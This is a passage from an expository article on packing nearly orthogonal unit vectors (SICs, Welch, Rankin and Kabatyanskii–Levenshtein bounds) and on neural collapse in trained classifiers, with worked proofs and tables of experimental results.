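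The first stage of the proof came in 2025, when Appleby, Flammia and Kopp used special values of a function from number theory to construct, for every d > 3, a set of d² matrices called a ghost SIC. The matrices were meant to satisfy the same equations as the projections onto the lines of a SIC, but they are not Hermitian and so do not correspond to lines. Two steps were missing. The first was the twisted convolution identity, a quadratic relation between the special values which ensures that each matrix equals its own square, as a projection must. The second was part of the Stark conjectures, which predict that such values are algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients) and describe the symmetries between them. A symmetry that exchanges √D and −√D, where D is a whole number that depends on d, preserves all the polynomial equations. If it also interacts with complex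 conjugation in the right way, it turns the ghost into a true SIC.

In September, Radchenko and Wheeler (2026) proved in *Real quadratic fields and finite quantum dilogarithms I* that the special values are algebraic, by finding a large system of polynomial equations that the values satisfy. They also proved the twisted convolution identity for lines. Appleby, Flammia and Kopp (2026) extended the identity to higher-dimensional subspaces in *The twisted convolution identity and ghost r-SICs from finite quantum dilogarithms*, and noted on 30 September that the symmetry was still missing.

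Radchenko and Wheeler supplied it in October, in *Stark units for real quadratic fields and reciprocity laws*. This proves Zauner's conjecture, as Van Loo and Oggier (2026) state in *Real Fiducial Vectors Only Exist in Dimensions d ≡ 3 (mod 4)*. Fallon and Iverson (2026), in *Conference signals*, write more cautiously that a solution "was just announced". In November, Garoufalidis, Radchenko and Wheeler (2026) used the new result in *Real quadratic fields and finite quantum dilogarithms II*. They rely on a symmetry that sends the special values to numbers of modulus 1, the modulus that the overlaps of a SIC must have after rescaling. Papers from earlier in the year, such as the problem list *Randomstrasse101* (2026), call the conjecture open.

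These results don't provide larger ETFs for a network with real activations. Even when the fiducial vector is real, multiplying by roots of unity makes most of the other vectors complex. We could store the real and imaginary parts separately, as 2d real numbers, but the inner product of two vectors would then be the real part of their complex inner product, which generally varies from pair to pair.

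### The best arrangement when there is no ETF

A set of n unit vectors in d dimensions with the lowest possible coherence is a *Grassmannian frame*. One exists for every d and n, because coherence is continuous on a closed and bounded set and so has a minimum. Every ETF is a Grassmannian frame. In the plane, n equally spaced lines are optimal, with coherence cos(180°/n). In three dimensions, any five of the six icosahedral axes are optimal, so the lowest possible coherence is the same for five lines as for six.

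When n is only slightly larger than d, Boris Bukh and Christopher Cox proved a stronger limit than the Welch bound. Let m = n − d. The Gram matrix G has rank at most d, so there is a projection P of rank m with GP = 0. The trace of GP is zero, and the diagonal entries of G, which are all 1, contribute the trace of P to it, which is m. The other terms must cancel this, so

μ Σ |Pᵢⱼ| ≥ m,

where the sum runs over all i ≠ j. Any upper limit on the sum therefore gives a lower limit on μ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to √(dm(n − 1)), which gives the Welch bound again. But equality requires all the |Pᵢⱼ| to be the same, and P would then describe n equiangular lines in m dimensions. By Gerzon's limit, that is impossible if n > m(m + 1)/2. Bukh and Cox found a smaller upper limit on the sum for this case, and for real vectors it gives

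μ ≥ 1/(βn − 1), with β = (2 + (m − 1)√(m + 2))/(m(m + 1)).

For m = 1 the Bukh–Cox bound is 1/(n − 1), the coherence of the simplex. For six vectors in four dimensions it is 1/3, while the Welch bound is 0.316. Six vectors achieve 1/3 if they form three pairs, with overlap −1/3 within each pair and +1/3 between pairs. Their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 2 (once), 4/3 (three times) and 0 (twice), so they fit in four dimensions. They are equiangular but not tight. Similar arrangements reach the Bukh–Cox bound whenever m is 1, 2, 3, 7 or 23 and n is a multiple of m(m + 1)/2.

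The Bukh–Cox bound improves only slightly on the Welch bound, by at most about 7% if m stays fixed and d grows. When n ≥ 2d and d ≥ 3, it is no stronger than the Welch bound. In that range, if no ETF exists, the lowest possible coherence is usually unknown, and the best candidates come from computer searches.

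## How many vectors fit when some overlap is allowed?

We can cap either the signed overlap, which still lets vectors point in opposite directions, or its absolute value, the coherence, which limits negative overlaps as much as positive ones. An antipodal pair, with overlap −1, is therefore the best possible pair by the first measure and the worst by the second. With a cap of 0, up to 2d vectors fit in d dimensions under the first measure, but only d under the second.

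### No positive overlaps

If every overlap must be strictly negative, at most d + 1 vectors fit. To prove it, suppose there are d + 2. The first d + 1 are linearly dependent, so some combination of them is zero. We move the terms with negative coefficients to the other side and get

Σ aᵢwᵢ = Σ bⱼwⱼ,

where all the coefficients are positive and no vector appears on both sides. Call this common vector v. If both sides contain vectors, then ‖v‖² is the sum of the products aᵢbⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, all of which are negative, and a squared length cannot be negative. So one side is empty and v = 0. But then the inner product of v with the last vector, the one we left out, is a sum of negative numbers that equals zero, which is also impossible. The simplex ETF shows that d + 1 vectors do fit.

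If overlaps may also be zero, the limit rises to 2d. Two facts about sums over all pairs, each vector with itself included, are enough to prove this. The overlaps add up to ‖Σwᵢ‖², which is at least 0, and their squares add up to at least n²/d, as in the proof of the Welch bound. Writing t for an overlap, we therefore have

Σ (t² + t) ≥ n²/d.

Each vector paired with itself has t = 1 and contributes 2 to the sum. Every other pair has t between −1 and 0, so its contribution, t² + t = t(t + 1), is at most 0. The sum is therefore at most 2n, so n²/d ≤ 2n and n ≤ 2d.

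The same argument also shows that only one arrangement of 2d vectors works. Equality requires every overlap to be 0 or −1 and the vectors to add up to zero. The inner product of any one vector with that sum is 1 plus its overlaps with the others. This must equal 0, so exactly one of those overlaps is −1. The vectors therefore form d antipodal pairs at right angles to each other, which make up an orthonormal basis and its negatives. Geometers call this shape the *orthoplex*, which is a square in the plane and an octahedron in three dimensions.

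### Rankin's bounds

In his paper on spherical caps, Rankin (1955) determined how low the largest signed overlap α of n unit vectors in d dimensions can be for all n ≤ 2d. His first bound, the simplex bound, is α ≥ −1/(n − 1). It holds because the squared length of the vectors' sum cannot be negative, and it underlies the Welch bound. Equality requires all the overlaps to be equal and the vectors to sum to zero. Only the simplex ETF satisfies both conditions, so equality is possible only when n ≤ d + 1.

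With d + 2 or more vectors in d dimensions, the overlaps cannot all be negative, so the largest overlap, α, is at least 0. This is Rankin's second bound, and n vectors can reach it if and only if n ≤ 2d. In 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible α is −1/4,096 for 4,097 vectors and 0 for any number of vectors from 4,098 to 8,192.

For n between d + 2 and 2d, any n corners of the orthoplex are optimal, but they are usually not the only solution. In a classification that Alcala and colleagues quote from *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric* (2020), every optimal set splits into mutually orthogonal blocks. At least n − d of these blocks have one more vector than they have dimensions, and any vectors left over are linearly independent. For six vectors in four dimensions, one solution is a tetrahedron plus an antipodal pair, and another is two equilateral triangles in perpendicular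 planes. For five vectors in three dimensions, two can sit at the poles and three on the equator. The three can slide along the equator without raising α as long as they stay at least 90° apart, so the set can change continuously from an octahedron with one corner missing to an arrangement with the three evenly spaced.

With more than 2d vectors, at least one overlap must be positive. *Small codes* (Balla, 2023) shows that when the number of vectors exceeds 2d by a fixed amount, the lowest possible α is of order 1/d. More generally, the maximum number of vectors stays about 2d as long as α is much smaller than d^(−2/3). When α reaches the order of d^(−2/3), a 1971 construction by Sidelnikov gives on the order of d^(4/3) vectors in infinitely many dimensions. For d = 4,096, these powers are 0.004 and 65,536, though the theorem leaves the constant factors open. The Welch bound on the coherence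 of 65,536 vectors in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.015.

Balla's proof starts from the same trace and rank inequality as the Welch bound, which needs an upper limit on the sum of squared overlaps. A cap on coherence gives that limit immediately. With only a cap on signed overlap, individual terms can be as large as 1, so Balla had to show that few terms can be large. This holds because vectors that point strongly away from u lie close to −u, and so have large positive overlaps with each other.

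### Signed or absolute overlap

The octahedron and the icosahedron each give six vectors in three dimensions. The octahedron's corners have a largest signed overlap of 0, the lowest possible for six vectors, but a coherence of 1. The six axes of the icosahedron have a coherence of 0.447, also the lowest possible, but their largest signed overlap is +0.447. This is true whichever direction we choose along each axis, because every overlap is ±0.447 and, with more than d + 1 vectors, at least one overlap is not negative. Which set serves a network better depends on how the network reads out its vectors.

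A classifier picks the class with the largest score. Suppose the biases are zero and the feature vector h equals wᵢ. The correct class then has a score of 1, and every other class j has a score of ⟨wⱼ, wᵢ⟩. The margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class is therefore 1 minus the largest signed overlap, which gives 1 for the octahedron and 0.553 for the icosahedral axes. A strongly negative overlap does no harm here, because it lowers the score of a wrong class. The three vectors at 120° have a margin of 3/2, and reversing one of them cuts the margin to 1/2 without changing the coherence.

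The toy model's ReLU readout also works better with negative overlaps than with positive ones, provided that few features are active. For example, an antipodal pair in one dimension has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The network stores x₁ − x₂ and reads out ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, their values partly or wholly cancel. When each feature is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs for p = 0.01. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a linear readout of the same pair. As the features become sparser, the share of their variance that the ReLU readout leaves unexplained shrinks towards zero, while even the best linear readout leaves at least half unexplained.

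Even with the ReLU, however, negative overlaps weaken the true signals when both features are active. An opposite pair in the octahedron can cancel completely, while two features on icosahedral axes reduce each other by at most 0.447 of a full-strength signal.

Coherence is the right measure when the readout is linear or when features can take either sign. When features can take either sign, only the lines through the vectors matter, and both vectors in an antipodal pair lie on the same line. The pair stores x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1 as the same number, so no readout can tell them apart.

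### Absolute overlaps up to 1/√d

Now suppose that no absolute overlap may exceed ε. For ε below 1/√d, we can solve the Welch bound for n:

n ≤ d(1 − ε²)/(1 − dε²).

If ε is less than 1/d, the right-hand side is less than d + 1, so at most d vectors fit. At ε = 1/d, one more vector fits, and the result is the simplex. At ε = 1/(2√d), the limit is only about 4d/3. In 4,096 dimensions, where 1/√d is 1/64 (about 0.0156), the limit is 6,936 vectors for ε = 0.01 and 52,233 for ε = 0.015.

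As ε approaches 1/√d, the denominator goes to zero and this formula stops giving any limit. Fourth powers of the overlaps supply one instead. By the inequality of Deregowska and Lewandowska, the fourth powers of the overlaps of real vectors add up to at least 3/(d + 2) times the sum of the squares, with the diagonal included in both sums. Let S be the sum of squares without the diagonal. If no squared overlap exceeds 1/d, the fourth powers off the diagonal add up to at most S/d, so

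n + S/d ≥ 3(n + S)/(d + 2),

which rearranges to S ≤ nd/2. Since S is also at least n²/d − n, it follows that n ≤ d(d + 2)/2.

In dimensions that are powers of 4, a construction from Kerdock's error-correcting codes reaches this limit. It consists of d/2 + 1 orthonormal bases, and any two vectors from different bases have an absolute overlap of exactly 1/√d. In four dimensions, there are three bases and 12 vectors. The first basis is the standard one. The other two consist of vectors of the form (±1, ±1, ±1, ±1)/2, with one vector taken from each opposite pair. The second basis uses those with an even number of minus signs, and the third uses those with an odd number. In 4,096 dimensions, there are 2,049 bases and 8,392,704 vectors, with a maximum absolute overlap of 1/64, or 0.015625. If the allowed overlap were 0.015, at most 52,233 vectors would fit.

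Complex vectors behave the same way. *Game of Sloanes*, for instance, describes 30 vectors in five complex dimensions with a coherence of 1/√5. Removing up to four of them leaves a set that still has the lowest possible coherence for its size.

For ε somewhat above 1/√d, the same steps give

n ≤ d(d + 2)(1 − ε²)/(3 − (d + 2)ε²),

a result known as the Levenshtein bound. In 4,096 dimensions it allows about 12.3 million vectors at ε = 0.02, so the count rises slowly again after the jump. This bound in turn stops working near √(3/d). Bounds that use sixth and higher powers take over from there, with limits that grow like d³, d⁴ and so on at successively larger multiples of 1/√d. Magsino, Mixon and Parshall (2019), in *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound*, plot the bounds for six dimensions. The Bukh–Cox bound is the strongest for eight and nine vectors, and the Welch bound then takes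 over until Gerzon's limit of 21. The orthoplex bound of 1/√6 is strongest from 22 to 24 vectors, and the Levenshtein bound after that.

### Exponentially many random vectors

If ε stays fixed while d grows, the number of vectors that fit grows exponentially, and random vectors are enough to prove it. Let each vector have d entries of ±1/√d, with signs chosen by independent coin flips. The overlap of two such vectors is the average of d independent random signs s₁, …, s_d. For any u > 0, the expected value of e^(us) for one sign is (e^u + e^(−u))/2, which is at most e^(u²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the signs add up to at least dε is then at most e^(du²/2 − udε). Setting u = ε gives e^(−dε²/2), and including the negative side doubles it:

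P(|overlap| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2).

A set of n vectors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair fails is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities, which is less than n² exp(−dε²/2). If n is at most exp(dε²/4), the probability of a failure is less than 1, so some choice of signs has no failing pair. In *Optimal universal sets for submodular functions*, Adamczyk, Ueltzen and Vondrák (2026) use this result with n fixed, to replace n orthogonal vectors with nearly orthogonal ones in about (4/ε²) ln n dimensions.

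For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the argument gives exp(10.24), or about 28,000 vectors. For ε = 0.2, it gives exp(40.96), or about 6 × 10¹⁷. At these sizes, a suitable set is guaranteed only to exist. With a tenth as many vectors, a random draw produces a suitable set at least 99% of the time.

This argument gives a weaker bound than necessary because it requires an entire random set to have no bad pairs. If we add vectors one at a time, each vector already chosen rules out at most a fraction 2 exp(−dε²/2) of all the sign vectors. We can therefore add another vector whenever we have fewer than ½ exp(dε²/2), and the exponent in this bound is twice the previous one. For ε = 0.1, the guarantee rises from 28,000 vectors to about 390 million. The same factor of two appears in *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026), a paper on how many artificial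 faces a recognition system can tell apart.

Even so, random choice is a poor method when ε is close to 1/√d. The Kerdock bases provide 8.4 million vectors at ε = 0.0156. Adding sign vectors one at a time is guaranteed to reach that number only when ε is at least about 0.09. For the argument that draws all the vectors at random at once, ε must be at least about 0.125.

Shi and colleagues point out that separation between pairs of directions doesn't guarantee that a network can recover the features from a sum of several directions, because many small overlaps can add up. A space may therefore fit many nearly orthogonal directions but support fewer usable features.

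### Upper limits for fixed ε

Noga Alon's upper limit on n uses the rank of the Gram matrix. Raise every entry of G to the power t. The result is the Gram matrix of the t-fold products behind Welch's higher-order bounds, so its rank is at most D, the binomial coefficient "d + t − 1 choose t". Its diagonal entries are still 1, while the others have shrunk to at most εᵗ in absolute value. If t is large enough that εᵗ ≤ 1/√n, the squares of all the entries add up to at most 2n. The trace and rank inequality then gives n² ≤ 2nD, so n ≤ 2D. Working out the required t leads to

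n ≤ exp(C dε² ln(1/ε))

for some constant C, when ε lies between roughly 1/√d and 1/2. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) states Alon's theorem for any symmetric matrix with 1s on the diagonal, whether or not it is a Gram matrix.

The exponent in Alon's upper bound is larger than the one from random vectors only by a factor of a constant times ln(1/ε), but the constant is large. In 4,096 dimensions with ε = 0.1, Welch's bound is tightest at order t = 110, where it limits the number of vectors to about 10²²⁰.

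Delsarte's linear programming method gives much smaller upper limits. It generalises the proof of the limit 2d, which used the polynomial t² + t. For each degree j there is a Gegenbauer polynomial pⱼ, with pⱼ(1) = 1, whose sum over all pairs is never negative for any set of unit vectors. We choose a combination f = 1 + a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … with no negative coefficients, such that f(t) ≤ 0 for every allowed overlap t. The sum of f over all pairs is at least n², because of the constant term, and at most n·f(1), because only the n pairs of a vector with itself can contribute anything positive. Hence n ≤ f(1).

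Several earlier bounds come from simple choices of f. For a negative cap s, f(t) = 1 − t/s gives Rankin's simplex bound. Choosing f(t) = d(t² + t) gives the bound 2d, and a multiple of t² − ε² gives the Welch bound.

In 1978 Kabatyanskii and Levenshtein used polynomials whose degree grows with d. Leaving aside factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, they obtained

n ≤ exp(d[(1 + a) ln(1 + a) − a ln a]), with a = ½(1/√(1 − ε²) − 1).

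This bound limits signed overlap, so it also applies to the stricter condition on absolute overlap. For 4,096 dimensions the numbers are roughly as follows.

| ε | One random draw | Adding one vector at a time | Kabatyanskii–Levenshtein limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 4 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 0.15 | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10⁶² |
| 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁰² |

In August 2026 an internal OpenAI model improved the Kabatyanskii–Levenshtein exponent for every fixed overlap between 0 and 1. The proof, in OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, attaches a subspace to each vector and rotates the two together, whereas the classical construction attaches a single vector. *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds* (2026) calls the companion result for binary codes small but conceptually important. For spheres, the gain at small overlaps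 is tiny. At an overlap of 0.1, the exponent per dimension falls from 0.017595 to 0.017589, which lowers the upper limit on the number of vectors in 4,096 dimensions by about 2.5%.

In October, Salmon determined the best exponent that Delsarte's method can give (*The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*, 2026). At an overlap of 0.1 it is also 0.017589, so real progress there needs a different method. The best exponent anyone can achieve by construction is 0.0050, smaller by a factor of 3.5. For small ε this factor is about ln(2/ε) + ½, so it grows as the allowed overlap shrinks.

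It isn't clear what an optimal set in this range would look like either. Cohn (2016) wrote in *Packing, coding, and ground states* that nobody knows whether to expect crystalline order or near-randomness in the closely related problem of packing spheres in high dimensions.

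## What is neural collapse, and does it help the network?

The cross-entropy loss has no term for the angles between classes, but the image classifiers of Papyan and colleagues approached a simplex anyway.

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets. The easiest was MNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten digits, and the hardest was ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of pictures. Training lasted 350 epochs, or passes through the data (300 for ImageNet), and continued long after the networks had labelled nearly every training picture correctly. They trained 480 networks with different learning rates, and for each dataset and architecture they kept the one with the best final test accuracy.

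### The four properties

Let h̄ᵢ be the mean feature vector of class i over the training set, h̄ the mean of all training features, and cᵢ = h̄ᵢ − h̄ the centred class mean. Let Σ_within be the covariance of the features around their own class means, and Σ_between the average of cᵢcᵢᵀ over the classes. The columns of the matrix C are the cᵢ, just as the columns of W are the class weight vectors. Neural collapse consists of four properties.

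| Property | In the limit | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|
| NC1: variability collapse | Σ_within = 0 | tr(Σ_within Σ_between⁺)/n |
| NC2: simplex | The cᵢ have equal lengths, and any two have cosine −1/(n − 1) | Relative spread of the lengths, spread of the cosines, and average distance of the cosines from −1/(n − 1) |
| NC3: self-duality | W/‖W‖ = C/‖C‖ | ‖W/‖W‖ − C/‖C‖‖² |
| NC4: nearest class mean | The class with the largest score is the one whose mean is nearest to h | Share of test pictures on which the two rules disagree |

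The ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions where it is not zero. If the class means form an exact simplex, the NC1 quantity is (n − 1)/n times the average squared distance of the features from their class mean, divided by the squared length of a centred mean. These distances are measured only along the directions that separate the class means.

NC4 follows from the other properties if the biases cancel the effect of h̄. The scores then rank the classes by ⟨cᵢ, h − h̄⟩. Since

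‖h − h̄ᵢ‖² = ‖h − h̄‖² − 2⟨cᵢ, h − h̄⟩ + ‖cᵢ‖²

and all the cᵢ are equally long, the largest inner product belongs to the nearest class mean. The converse fails. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, report that NC4 holds whenever training accuracy approaches 100%, whether or not the other three properties do. It is therefore poor evidence for a simplex.

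### What the uncentred means look like

The simplex appears only after we subtract the global mean. Suppose the uncentred means h̄ᵢ have length 1 and a common overlap s. After centring, their inner products are −(1 − s)/n and their squared lengths are (n − 1)(1 − s)/n, so their cosines are −1/(n − 1) whatever the value of s. NC2 would therefore hold whether the uncentred means were orthogonal or all overlapped by 0.9.

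The orthogonal case from the standard construction of a simplex ETF matters in practice when the last hidden layer ends in a ReLU. No feature then has a negative entry, so the uncentred means cannot have negative overlaps and cannot themselves form a simplex. *Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) reports that theoretical models of ReLU features predict collapsed means with little overlap. In the paper's trained networks, on three ten-class datasets, between 51% and 79% of the units in the last hidden layer were inactive for some classes and active for others. On CIFAR-100, this was true of almost every unit. We would expect this if the means were nearly orthogonal, though two classes can still share many active units.

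A classifier can therefore have weight vectors with pairwise cosine −1/(n − 1) and class means at right angles. This is possible because the global mean of equally long, equiangular vectors is orthogonal to every cᵢ, so it adds nothing to any score.

Papyan and colleagues found that the centred class means become equal in length, with equal angles between them. Because the centred means sum to zero, these equalities determine the angle.

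### How close networks come

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units for 300 epochs with squared-error loss. They measured NC2 as the distance between the Gram matrix of the centred means and that of a simplex, both scaled to norm 1. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Classes | NC1 before training | NC1 at the end | NC2 before training | NC2 at the end |
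|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.25 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 2.85 | 0.002 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 1.27 | 0.19 |

At the final NC1 values, the distance from a typical feature vector to its class mean is roughly 4% to 7% of the length of a centred mean, or 19% on CIFAR-10. The angles between the centred means are less exact. If these means had equal lengths, an NC2 distance of 0.19 would put a typical cosine off by about 0.07 from its target of −0.11 with 10 classes, and by about 0.02 from its target of −0.01 with 100.

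Random directions in so many dimensions also form a rough simplex. If we drew 100 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and centred them, their NC2 distance would be about 0.15, lower than the trained networks reached on CIFAR-100. For ten directions it would be about 0.04. Training spreads out class means that start far from equally spaced, but a small NC2 value doesn't show that training has found an unusually good arrangement.

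Ordinary cross-entropy training can fall much further short. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, measured the effective rank of the centred means, which reaches n − 1 only if they spread equally over n − 1 directions. Because the centred means sum to zero, equal spread forces them to be a simplex. A ResNet trained with cross-entropy reached 8.6 out of 9 on CIFAR-10 but only 57.1 out of 99 on CIFAR-100. The same architecture reached 9.0 and 99.0 with their NONL loss, which rescales all features and weight vectors to unit length and compares each class's weight vector with every picture in the batch from another class. They attribute the shortfall of cross-entropy to the fact that a network can keep lowering that loss by making its features longer, without improving any angle.

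The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also matters. Zhao and colleagues compared several optimisers in about 3,900 training runs. In one comparison, on Fashion-MNIST, NC1 ended at 0.05 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. The distance between W/‖W‖ and C/‖C‖, which starts at about 1.4, ended at 0.35 with SGD, 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW.

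Adam and AdamW differ mainly in how they apply weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero. Adam adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling each entry separately, while AdamW applies it after the rescaling. Under cross-entropy, the gradients of the n class weight vectors always add up to zero, so with SGD only weight decay can change the sum of these vectors. It shrinks the sum exponentially to zero, as a simplex requires. With Adam and AdamW, the rescaled gradients no longer cancel. For a simplified AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum settles at a value other than zero, even if the features already form a perfect simplex. The class means can still come close to a simplex. In its best run, AdamW had the lowest NC2 value of the four optimisers compared, although its weights remained poorly aligned with the means.

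### Where the pattern weakens

Papyan and colleagues used classes of equal size. If some classes have far fewer examples than others, the simplex geometry no longer holds. In 2021 Fang and colleagues described an extreme form of this, called minority collapse. According to the summary in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025), when the share of the small classes falls below a critical threshold, their features shrink towards the origin and their weight vectors become constant. The classifier then has no direction along which to tell the small classes apart.

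Related classes also make the angles between class means less equal. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel of an image or every point of a 3D scan. Some classes cover far more area than others, and certain classes tend to occur together. In *Understanding Imbalanced Semantic Segmentation Through Neural Collapse*, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) found that the cosines between class means vary much more in segmentation than in image classification.

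Wrong labels cause a different problem. Several standard datasets contain mislabelled pictures, which can keep a network from ever reaching 100% training accuracy. Papyan and colleagues therefore date the late phase of training from 99.9% accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet). If a network does fit a wrong label and collapses completely, the picture's features end up at the mean of the wrong class, because NC1 groups pictures by label.

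Earlier layers collapse less than the last one. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2022) trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits and found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the one before it later and less, and the first layer least. They call this evidence preliminary, but Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also found that NC1 falls with depth.

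Collapse also requires training long enough to fit the training set, so the features of a network that sees each example at most once do not collapse. Hui and colleagues note that large models often train this way, and that such networks can perform as well as networks that fit their training data completely. Language models raise a further problem because they have many more classes than a simplex in their feature space can hold. Training loss does not reliably indicate collapse either. Zhao and colleagues show two runs with almost the same final loss but clearly different NC values.

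### Fixing the simplex in advance

If the weight vectors are going to form a simplex anyway, we can fix them as one at the start and train only the other layers, but the features then have to turn towards directions chosen without regard to where they began. *Guiding Neural Collapse* (Markou, Ajanthan and Gould, 2024) instead rotates the simplex to fit the features. At every training step, the method finds the rotation that brings a standard simplex closest to a running average of the centred class means, and uses the rotated simplex as the classifier. Several rotations can fit equally well, so a small penalty keeps each one near the previous one.

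They compared this guided simplex with a fixed simplex and with ordinary learned weights. All three versions used features and weights of fixed length. These are median test accuracies over five runs, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Learned, epoch 50 | Fixed, epoch 50 | Guided, epoch 50 | Learned, epoch 200 | Fixed, epoch 200 | Guided, epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
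| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 86.7 | 71.0 | 88.3 | 90.3 | 72.5 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 45.9 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 51.3 | 48.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG13 | 60.8 | 60.1 | 62.4 | 67.5 | 62.8 | 67.1 |
| STL10, ResNet50 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 62.8 |
| STL10, VGG13 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 68.8 | 81.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 52.6 | 58.9 | 63.4 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 65.4 |

The guided simplex is ahead in six of the seven rows at epoch 50 but in only three at epoch 200, so its main benefit is speed. This is probably true of ImageNet too, despite the gap of five points. The designers of the optimiser that Markou and colleagues used had earlier reached 65.5% with learned weights after 350 epochs, while the guided version peaks at around epoch 80. The fixed simplex is less reliable. Its runs on CIFAR-10 with VGG13 ended between 57% and 91%.

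Guidance can also use a lot of memory. When Markou and colleagues passed gradients through the rotation step, training ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 took 18.9 gigabytes of memory instead of 2.6. They left those gradients out for ImageNet, and on small datasets the method did about as well without them.

In experiments by Koromilas and colleagues, using a fixed simplex made no real difference to accuracy, which stayed within 0.2 percentage points of that of cross-entropy with learned weights on all four datasets. On ImageNet, both scored 75.4%.

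A fixed simplex prevents the weight vectors of small classes from merging, so it might help more when classes are unequal. Koromilas and colleagues tested this on versions of CIFAR in which the smallest class had 1% as many pictures as the largest. The fixed simplex raised accuracy from 70.2% to 71.3% with 10 classes but lowered it from 37.4% to 36.2% with 100. NONL, which learns its weight vectors, reached 76.3% with 10 classes and 40.0% with 100.

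In segmentation, Zhong and colleagues found that a classifier fixed to a simplex scored lower than a learned one on both benchmarks they tried (26.5 against 27.8, and 43.6 against 44.5). They argue that the classifier should be free to adapt to related classes. Results improved when they kept the learned classifier and added a second one during training, fixed to a simplex, that acts only on the class means.

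### Training data and test data

Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse improves accuracy on new images. Between the first epoch with no training errors and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and network, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three falls were on ImageNet, where DenseNet dropped from 65.0% to 62.4%. The networks also became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the image.

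This evidence is weaker than it looks. Collapse and test accuracy both change as training continues, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. Papyan and colleagues also chose each learning rate by the test error at the last epoch, which favours that epoch.

In *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) link generalization to the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. After the training error reaches zero, the loss can still fall if this margin grows. They prove an upper bound on the test error that decreases as the margins grow. In this account, generalization improves because the margins grow, and collapse accompanies that growth.

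Their other experiment shows that equally collapsed networks can differ in test accuracy. They fixed the classifier to a simplex and trained the same network ten times from the same random seed, changing only which class got which corner. In ten more runs, they rotated the whole simplex. All the networks fitted the training set perfectly, but their test accuracies differed considerably. Moving the target relative to the starting weights is a bit like choosing a new seed, so part of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

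Other results agree with this. A review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which networks trained with different optimisers all collapsed on the training data but differed in test performance. When Zhao and colleagues gradually changed the optimiser from AdamW to Adam, collapse grew steadily stronger while validation accuracy hardly changed. *CÆNL* (2026) reports a theoretical result by Hong and Ling that a network can collapse and still perform poorly on test data if the signal in the data is weak.

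Hui and colleagues asked whether the features of new pictures collapse at all. In the strong version of test collapse, the features of every new picture land on the mean of its correct class. In the weak version, they land on one of n points, which may be the wrong one for that picture. Collapse on the training set happens for training sets of any size, but strong test collapse can't, because a network trained on only ten pictures would then have to classify new pictures as well as possible.

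Neither version occurred in Hui and colleagues' experiments. The spread of the training features fell towards zero in many of the networks, while the spread of the test features levelled off well above zero. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test features became more concentrated and the training features less so, at least within the training time they used. They conclude that collapse is mainly an optimisation phenomenon, and the later evidence supports this.

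### The cost of discarding variation

NC1 removes all differences between pictures of the same class. The classifier doesn't need these differences, but they might be useful for a later task. Hui and colleagues give an extreme example. Ten kinds of picture are sorted into two groups of five, and a network trained to tell the groups apart maps every picture, including ones it wasn't trained on, to one of two points. No classifier that uses these features can get more than 20% right on the original ten kinds, because it must give the same answer for all five kinds in a group.

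They tested a milder version on CIFAR-10, with four kinds of vehicle as one class and four kinds of animal as the other. They saved the network at several stages of training and retrained each copy to recognise all eight kinds. The more collapsed copies ended up less accurate. This fits the argument, but those copies had usually trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of collapse from that of training time.

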